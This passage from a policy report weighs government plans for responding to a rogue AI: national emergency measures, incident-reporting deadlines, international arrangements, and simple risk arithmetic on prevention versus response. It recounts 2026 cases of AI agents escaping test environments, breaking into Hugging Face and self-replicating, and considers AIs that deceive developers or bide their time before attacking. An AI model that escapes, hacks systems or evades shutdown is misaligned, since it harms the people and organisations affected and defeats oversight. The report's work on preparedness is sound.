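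Officials also need a way to talk that the AI can't listen to or disrupt. Participants in one run of RAND's exercise pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet system. A plan might therefore need radios that don't depend on the internet and a printed list of names.

#### Informing the public and recovering

A government that blames a rogue AI for a power cut may not be believed, especially if it has good reason to avoid blaming itself or another country. Chatham House cites the origins of COVID-19 as an example of how a lack of evidence can lead to conspiracy theories and political division. It recommends making evidence from independent sources available.

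Recovery begins with deciding who may lift the emergency measures and what evidence they need, since a few dormant copies of the AI could restart the outbreak. Zhang and colleagues recommend investigations that look for failures without punishing the people involved, because staff are more honest when they don't fear for their jobs. Companies and governments can then base a regular exercise on the incident.

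### What governments had in place by December 2026

None of the governments compared here has published a plan that covers all these steps.

| Government | In place | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| China | AI security in the national emergency plan; response guidelines for AI companies | Rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security |
| United States | State reporting laws; a voluntary federal testing framework | No published federal response plan |
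| European Union | Powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies | Little reach over copies that nobody is selling |
| United Kingdom | Loss of control in a government AI risk register | No clear emergency powers over AI companies |
| Australia | General crisis framework | No category for AI incidents |

#### China

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs "mass monitoring and prevention". Guidelines for generative AI providers followed in September. They divide incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

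Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* calls China the only country with a national-level plan for an AI crisis. That is fair as a comparison with other countries, but listing AI as a hazard is much less than planning for a rogue AI. Zhang and colleagues write that China's rules still mainly target harmful content and security problems, and that measures to reduce catastrophic risk are underdeveloped.

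China's advantage is its established emergency system, which already assigns responsibilities and can mobilise resources quickly. In early 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments. Regulators soon restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies because of data security concerns. This is some evidence that regulators can act quickly, but the organisations had strong reasons to comply and the software did not resist removal.

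#### The United States

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan left open questions about who has the authority to do what, according to the think tank CNAS (2025). The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* states that "reporting is not response". No federal plan sets out what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold.

Governments may have plans that the public can't see. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House worked with AI companies on secret safety measures after the summer's incidents, while lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". In August, the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not released the framework by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Secrecy may protect details that an attacker could use, but it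 also prevents hospitals and small cloud companies from rehearsing the plans.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger government powers over AI companies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Another bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act the same week in July, which would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, explains that the secretary would first have to find an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in property damage, from one incident. An order could last 45 days at first and then 90.

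The FRONTIER Act would also make this the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a leading model because of catastrophic risk. Congress would therefore have to reconcile it with the Homeland Security bill before passing both. The Canary analysis adds that the FRONTIER Act provides no investigators or money and doesn't explain how Commerce should coordinate with the agencies that would handle cyber defence and criminal investigation. Officials might lose hours working out how to coordinate in an emergency.

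None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws.

State laws are the main binding rules for now. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Both laws require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

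#### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Those who follow it agree to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five.

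Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may soon test these powers. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open them as soon as that month, because the companies' agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The agents were not in products on sale in Europe, however, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think an exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Act has a gap at the stage when a developer has the best chance of stopping a system.

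Even if the Commission wins that argument, it would be fining a company months after the failure. Fines can help with prevention by making the next developer more careful, but they can't stop an AI that no company controls.

#### The United Kingdom and Australia

In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the UK government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a ...". *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, by Nathan Gevao of the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the think tank's proposals for an AI bill, which would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to models. The think tank published *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control* in February 2026.

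Ministers' answers to Parliament that winter suggest planning was at an early stage. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said the National Risk Register treats AI as a chronic risk, and that loss of control appears in a separate register kept by the technology department. A chronic risk is a long-term challenge, so this label gives emergency planners no particular event to prepare for. In another answer with the same title, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) described research but named no coordinating body when asked how departments coordinate their preparations for a loss of control.

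The government then broke up the technology department. According to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute is moving to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office is closer to the prime minister, so a warning could reach the top of government sooner. In a report on its Resilience Action Plan, the UK Government (2026) also invited views on its coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which provides the national framework for responding to crises. The review is an obvious chance to add powers over data centres and AI companies.

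However, people may not believe a warning from a technical body that is close to political leaders if they suspect that politicians influence its findings. Staff at the US centre for AI safety, which is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on the country's existing crisis framework. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, writing in Open Forum, warn that officials would probably treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident. The framework defines a cyber incident as an event affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. That definition covers an AI that breaks into a bank but may not cover one that rents a server under a false name and pays its bills, so it could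 be unclear which minister is in charge.

### Whether reporting deadlines are fast enough

The table applies these deadlines to OpenAI's case, in which the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026 and lost access on 13 July. It shows when a report would have been due under three deadline lengths, depending on which event the deadline is counted from.

| Event that starts the clock | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
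|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see agents using the shared server to reach other machines (27 June) | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| Responders find accounts the agents installed (about 5 July) | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI realises its agents broke into Hugging Face (20 July) | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

If reporting deadlines had run from 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have given officials 11 days' warning of the break-in. A report due within 15 days could have arrived while the agents were already inside Hugging Face. If the deadlines had run only from when OpenAI understood what had happened, none would have helped. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before any of those reports would have been due.

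When a reporting deadline starts matters at least as much as how many hours it allows. A deadline that runs from discovery has no effect while an incident remains undiscovered, as Anthropic's first case did for months. It also gives companies a reason not to investigate a strange alert too closely, since they may never have to report an incident if they never work out what happened.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also define incidents differently. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It has a separate category for models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but the break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified under either category. The FRONTIER Act would cover a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which the Canary analysis interprets to include any model that escapes its test environment.

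A broader definition would produce many more reports. Anthropic's search of its own records flagged 9.2 million transcripts but found only four serious incidents. Officials could not read a report on every flag. A better rule might require a very brief report once an employee confirms that an agent has got out of its test environment, with details to follow.

Officials would also need to act on the report. OpenAI staff saw the alert in June and decided the test could continue. A state official with less information might well have agreed, and neither state's reporting law lets officials stop a test. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that mandatory reporting needs to come with the ability to investigate serious incidents and a well-defined government response.

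The right deadline for reporting an AI that copies itself depends on how fast it spreads. If the number of copies doubled every two weeks, it would grow by about 16 per cent within New York's 72-hour deadline, which would be tolerable, but would more than double within California's ordinary 15-day deadline, which would not. In Palisade's laboratory chain, each new copy took a little under an hour, so a chain at that pace could add about 80 copies, one after another, before a 72-hour report was due. Written reports can help governments learn from a case like that, but stopping it would require faster contact, such as a phone call.

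### Arrangements between countries

Every group in RAND's exercise thought that an effective response would need help from other countries, including China, and wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before the crisis. The channel would be most useful in the first hours, when each government might suspect the other. The two sides could exchange technical evidence, such as the addresses of infected machines, and check whether both were under attack, since a denial of responsibility proves little by itself.

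Chatham House recommends drafting agreements now and signing them when a crisis creates the political will. Its example is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A US-led draft of the amendment, which phases down a group of industrial gases, was ready years before countries agreed on it. Chatham House thinks such a draft should settle the main obligations in advance, have separate parts that governments can match to the crisis, and use existing bodies for enforcement where possible.

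MIRI's draft treaty covers prevention, and a treaty for response could be much narrower. Countries might promise to disconnect specific servers within six hours of another member's request, then examine the evidence together. In the earlier example of an agent on rented foreign servers, a six-hour rule would cut the response from 130 hours to 16, well within the 72-hour window. Governments could misuse such a rule to disrupt a rival's companies, so they would probably accept it only if disconnections were short and false requests were penalized.

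Existing promises are much looser. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert about an agent running in an American or Chinese data centre might therefore not reach the government that could switch it off.

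Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Chatham House expects consensus-based forums to be too slow for an emergency, though they can help countries agree in advance on common terms and what counts as unacceptable. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis without waiting for a global agreement, and the United States and China could do the same for AI.

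## Dividing effort between prevention and response

No government is fully prepared to prevent or respond to a rogue AI, so each has to choose what to work on first. A good choice depends on how often each defence would fail, how much it would cost to improve, and how many threats would leave time for a response. Nobody knows these numbers, but simple arithmetic can show which matter most.

### Three layers of defence

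*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe that might threaten civilisation. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone, for example because some people live in isolated places or have several years of stored food. Writers on rogue AI usually use "resilience" more broadly, to cover infrastructure and institutions.

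A threat has to get past all three layers to cause extinction, so

chance of extinction = c × g × e.

Here c is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then kills everyone.

Suppose c is 0.2, g is 0.5 and e is 0.1. The chance of extinction is their product, 0.01, and halving any one of the three cuts it to 0.005. Subtracting 0.05 from e also cuts it to 0.005, but subtracting 0.05 from g only lowers it to 0.009. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three chances people can halve the most times.

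If a response is almost certain to fail, halving its chance of failure may be very hard. A large asteroid impact would cause global damage almost at once, so there is little point in planning to contain it. It makes more sense to spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. People who think any response to a superintelligence would fail make a similar argument about AI.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also apply their scheme to an AI that unexpectedly learns very fast and kills people so that they can't interfere with its goals. They expect this threat to grow in a few very large steps. That leaves few chances to respond, although blocking even one step could make a big difference. The third layer may also be weaker than usual, because an AI trying to kill everyone, unlike an asteroid, can anticipate people's survival plans.

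They conclude that with a large enough budget, it is usually best to invest in all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer eventually run out. With a small budget, it might be best to spend all the money on a single layer.

The calculation covers only extinction. Someone who also wants to avoid smaller disasters has more reason to favour prevention, because it stops disasters of every size, while the last layer makes a difference only once a global catastrophe is under way.

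### Threats with and without a response window

Some rogue AIs might leave no time for any response, so the three-layer model needs a small change. Let p be the chance that prevention fails over some period, such as a decade. Let w be the share of the resulting threats that leave a response window, and r the chance that the response to one of those fails. The chance of a rogue AI that nobody stops is then

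p × [(1 − w) + w × r].

The first term in the brackets covers threats that leave no time to respond, which always succeed. The second covers threats that leave time to respond but succeed anyway.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.2, w is 0.6 and r is 0.5. The risk is then 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.3), or 0.14. Halving p cuts the risk to 0.07, while halving r cuts it only to 0.11, because a better response does not reduce the risk from threats that leave no time to respond. Even a response that never failed would leave a risk of 0.08.

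The table keeps p at 0.2 and r at 0.5 and changes the share of threats that leave time.

| w | Risk now | After halving p | After halving r | Cut in p that equals halving r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.085 | 0.155 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.055 | 0.065 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |

Halving p always helps at least as much as halving r, but it may cost far more. When w is 0.6, halving r helps as much as cutting p by 21 per cent. If the money needed to halve r would cut p by only 10 per cent, improving the response is clearly the better use of it. When w is 0.3, the 10 per cent cut in p is slightly better than halving r.

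The ranking can also reverse when the options differ in their chances of winning political support. Suppose a treaty would halve p but has a 20 per cent chance of coming into force, while a response plan would halve r and has an 80 per cent chance. With w at 0.6, the average risk is 0.126 if everyone works on the treaty and 0.116 if everyone works on the plan. The treaty becomes the better choice if its chance rises above about 34 per cent, which campaigners might be able to achieve.

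The ranking can also change as defences improve. The first halving of r lowers the risk by 0.03, but the second lowers it by only 0.015, because a growing share of the remaining risk comes from threats that leave no time to respond. A country that already responds well therefore has more reason to spend its next dollar on prevention, or on gaining more time to respond.

### What the formula leaves out

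The formula assumes that prevention stops threats at random. Suppose 100 dangerous systems would get past today's prevention, and 60 of them would leave time for a response that works half the time. Then 30 of those 60 and all of the other 40 would succeed, for a total of 70. A new safeguard that stopped 50 of the 100 systems at random would halve that number to 35. If it stopped 50 clumsy systems that would have left time for a response, 45 would still succeed. If it stopped all 40 systems that leave no time and 10 of the others, only 25 would succeed.

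A safety test that catches clumsy systems may achieve less than its success rate suggests, because responders might have stopped those systems anyway. Limiting the most powerful training runs could achieve more if those runs produce the systems that leave responders the least time to act.

Some measures improve both prevention and response. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch" that would let them monitor dangerous AI development and stop it on demand. Its main purpose is prevention, but its records of who owns which chips would also help investigators find a rogue AI. In the illustration, a measure that lowered both p and r by a fifth would cut the risk from 0.14 to about 0.10, slightly more than halving r would.

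Other measures strengthen one kind of defence but weaken the other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that blaming people for creating a catastrophic risk makes them more careful, but may also lead them to hide what has gone wrong. A large fine for letting an agent escape could prevent some escapes but delay reports of those that still happen. Safety filters on commercial models also hindered the response to an incident in July 2026, when they blocked Hugging Face's investigators.

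### Complacency and deterrence

A good emergency plan may make developers less careful. Halving r lowers the risk in the illustration from 0.14 to 0.11, but the gain disappears if developers rely on the plan and let p rise from 0.2 to about 0.25. OpenAI's chief scientist has warned against using the need for defensive AI as an excuse for recklessness. Regulators could limit this effect by holding developers to the same standards even if emergency plans improve.

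Relying on prevention can cause complacency as well. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that many safety proposals make the world more fragile. If weak models spread first, people can build up what he calls an "immune system" and strengthen it as models improve. If a strict ban holds for years and then fails, the first model people have to deal with is a very strong one. He thinks people should assume that every model can escape and copy itself.

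Ajeya Cotra replies that this assumes defenders will win if they get enough practice, which may be false if powerful AI systems work together against people. She says it also assumes there will be a clear warning if practice won't be enough. Narayanan accepts that he assumes both. The incidents of 2026 gave people some of the practice he wants, but only against agents that their developers could switch off.

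Resilience may also deter a rogue AI, as Gruetzemacher suggests. This applies only to adversaries, since an accident doesn't plan anything.

A deterred system might wait for a better opportunity. Suppose an attack today would succeed a quarter of the time, while an attack after several years of preparation would always succeed. Deterring the system then reduces the risk only if the chance that it attacks later is less than one in four. Developers could lower that chance by using the delay to retrain or replace the system. If they leave it running and trust it more each year, deterrence could make the outcome worse.

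### Those who would halt development

People who want to halt the development of more capable AI generally expect w to be very low for the systems that worry them most. Barnett and Scher describe loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. They are also pessimistic about "defensive acceleration" (investing heavily in defensive technology to keep ahead of attackers) because some weapons, particularly biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. They call a halt an incomplete strategy and still want research into emergency plans for governments and AI projects.

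In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the first anniversary of the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) treat the summer's incidents as a serious warning. They repeat a description of the agents at OpenAI as a series of secret AI "civilizations" that started again after people wiped them out. The facts also fit a more optimistic view of response, since people did eventually stop the agents.

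Supporters of a halt should become more open to relying on response if researchers found a reliable way to read an AI's aims, because that method could reveal dangers that now come without warning. It would also count against their view, but less strongly, if defenders repeatedly found and removed capable AI systems hidden on realistic test networks. Yudkowsky expects an AI to behave differently once it can win, so he could accept those test results and still doubt that they apply to a superintelligence.

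Evidence that secret training is easy would also weaken the case for a halt, because it would show that a halt lowers p by less than its supporters hope, though w would stay the same.

A halt can also be temporary. In AI Futures' scenario *AI 2040*, people delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. They also deliberately put the world's chips under a standing threat of destruction, a state called "mutually assured compute destruction" by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

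### Those who would put resilience first

Arguments for resilience predate the incidents of 2026. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many plans for managing AI focus on changing what systems can do and who may use them, and argued that society should also improve its ability to adapt.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They set out this view in November when announcing a new research organisation, STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the slower pace of human and organisational change will determine how fast it transforms society. They criticise some of the AI industry's fiercest opponents for sharing its assumption that superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle, which leads those opponents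 to treat slower AI progress as the main way to stay safe.

If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, most dangers would develop slowly enough for people to respond, so w would be high. But slow adoption by companies and governments is weak evidence about rogue AI, which could cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker can do this.

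Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about safety depends on whether defenders benefit from new abilities as much as attackers do. After the first internet worms spread, people improved browsers and operating systems, paid researchers to report flaws and automated the search for them. Attackers could use the same automated tools, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids could be at real risk during the next such period. Their essay is mainly about criminals and other people who misuse AI, who may be easier to adapt to than an AI that is cleverer than the defenders.

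They also doubt that restrictions would give defenders much more time. They argue that competitors can match the leading models within months, and that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat a strategy of keeping models scarce. This is a strong objection to relying on restrictions alone, but a few months could still be valuable if defenders had a specific job to finish, such as fixing a flaw in every major cloud service.

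Narayanan says he would consider slowing AI if attackers gained more than defenders as models improved, and he wants regular contests between automated attackers and defenders to measure this. He would also revise many of his views if AI companies were letting their systems manage teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. STABL plans to test repeatedly whether agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If later agents succeed, faster self-improvement becomes more likely and the case for a high w weakens.

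#### Whether resilience is still neglected

A neglected defence may deserve more effort because the first improvements are often the easiest. But people may have neglected it because the problem is hard, so even the first improvements could be difficult.

Funding has also changed. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". That is a very large sum for a supposedly neglected area, but much of it could go to problems such as job losses or misinformation, which would do little to help anyone find a rogue AI. Funders would need to know how much of it pays for work such as tracing copies, hardening power stations or rehearsing shutdowns to judge whether resilience to rogue AI is still neglected.

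#### Whether resilience is politically easier

Gruetzemacher prefers resilience because governments can start hardening infrastructure immediately, whereas a pause in AI development is politically contentious and nobody knows whether alignment is solvable. He says existing work focuses almost entirely on prevention and alignment because people assume a loss of control would be unmanageable.

One of his two kinds of resilience turns "impossible" cases into "extremely costly" ones, which raises w. The other makes a shutdown less harmful, which lowers r because leaders become more willing to order one. In the illustration, raising w from 0.6 to 0.8 would cut the risk from 0.14 to 0.12, and halving r alone would cut it to 0.11. Doing both would cut it to 0.08, a slightly larger reduction than the two separate reductions combined, because the better response would apply to more of the threats.

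His claim about politics is harder to accept. He notes that no state has acted on the existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. One possible reason, which Kapoor and Narayanan give, is that resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and hospitals, utilities and local governments to act on what they learn. Fewer people may object to resilience than to restricting an AI company, but a president can impose restrictions with much less help.

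The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives governments a more selfish reason to act. Accidents, misuse and disruption reduce what a country gains from AI, so even a small advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive advantage. This argument might persuade officials who don't believe in rogue AI, but it might also steer money towards dealing with common accidents and away from the rare measures that matter most against an adversary, such as secure manual controls at power plants.

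Government budgets are a fairly direct test of Gruetzemacher's claim. If governments still haven't funded basic measures after the incidents of 2026, resilience is probably harder than he suggests. If they build backup systems while talks on limiting AI make no progress, he will have been right about what is feasible, though not necessarily about whether it is enough.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

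Helen Toner bases her approach in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on how quickly AI gets cheaper. Reaching the frontier costs more every year, but matching a fixed level of ability soon costs much less. She writes that an ability that needed one of the world's best computing clusters can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that tried to keep such an ability scarce forever would have to watch a growing number of people and would become less effective over time.

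Toner calls the delay before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They might teach the operators of critical infrastructure about new kinds of attack, build better defensive software, or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of dangerous abilities, or by forecasting those abilities earlier. Toner therefore supports some limits on the spread of models, but only to gain time that people use to prepare.

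Palisade's tests suggest that the buffer for self-replication could be short. An open model that runs on one chip set up working copies more often than Claude Opus 4, a leading model a year earlier. A defender who began preparing when the leading model first succeeded would have had about a year at most.

Toner limits her argument to misuse and says she feels "much less sanguine" that adaptation will help against AI systems smarter than people. If AI advances so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years, she is pessimistic even about misuse. Her approach assumes that an ability appears in a few controlled places before it spreads. A system that becomes uncontrollable inside the first company to build it would leave no time to adapt.

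Her distinction still helps with dividing effort between prevention and response. Governments can realistically limit who trains models at the frontier, but they can't stop someone from keeping eight chips in a basement. Chip controls therefore make more sense against the most capable future systems, and adaptation against the modest models that will soon be everywhere.

How long past buffers lasted and what defenders achieved during them would be good evidence for or against this plan. The case for restricting new abilities is stronger if they reach cheap models within weeks, or if hospitals and power companies need more time to prepare than the buffer gives them.

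### Riding out the transition

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it and remaining able to respond. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply lessons from the Cold War to the race for AGI. They worry that governments will take dangerous risks if they expect the first country to build AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it.

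The strategy works only if being second is survivable. For a conflict between states, this is much like assuming a high w. The strategy also assumes that governments control their AI systems. A government can deter another government by threatening what that government values, but a rogue AI may have no territory or population to protect. Defenders would therefore have to deter it mainly by making it likely to fail.

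The strategy could still reduce the danger from rogue AI. A government that isn't afraid of coming second can more easily let its developers take time over safety, which would lower p. Some of the same infrastructure would also help in responding to a rogue AI. The case for the strategy would weaken if the first country to build AGI could disable its rivals' defences almost at once, or if developers kept racing even after their governments felt secure.

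### The value of finding out first

Much of this disagreement is about w, so better information about w could improve the decision. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, and a budget could either cut p by 20 per cent or halve r.

| Choice | Risk if w is 0.3 | Risk if w is 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Cut p by 20 per cent | 0.136 | 0.088 | 0.112 |
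| Halve r | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.110 |
| Find out w, then choose | 0.136 | 0.065 | 0.1005 |

A funder who has to guess which option is better gains about 0.03 from either. Finding out first raises the gain to about 0.04. But the money has no effect during the delay, so in this example waiting is better only if less than about a quarter of the risk falls in that period. A six-month study may easily be worth the delay, but waiting for certainty could use up the time in which prevention was possible.

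Several proposals would keep options open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action", under which the United States would spend money now on tools for monitoring advanced AI, verifying possible agreements and responding to crises. *Radical Optionality* assumes that nobody yet knows how transformative AI will arrive or how best to govern it, but that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* include measures to show governments more of what happens inside automated AI research and to develop verification technology faster. Such measures could help with both prevention and response.

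Some options remain available longer than others. A government can stockpile food next year almost as easily as this year, but each year of unrecorded chip sales makes a later halt harder to enforce, and nobody can recall published model weights. A government that is unsure about w could therefore start with the options it would lose soonest.
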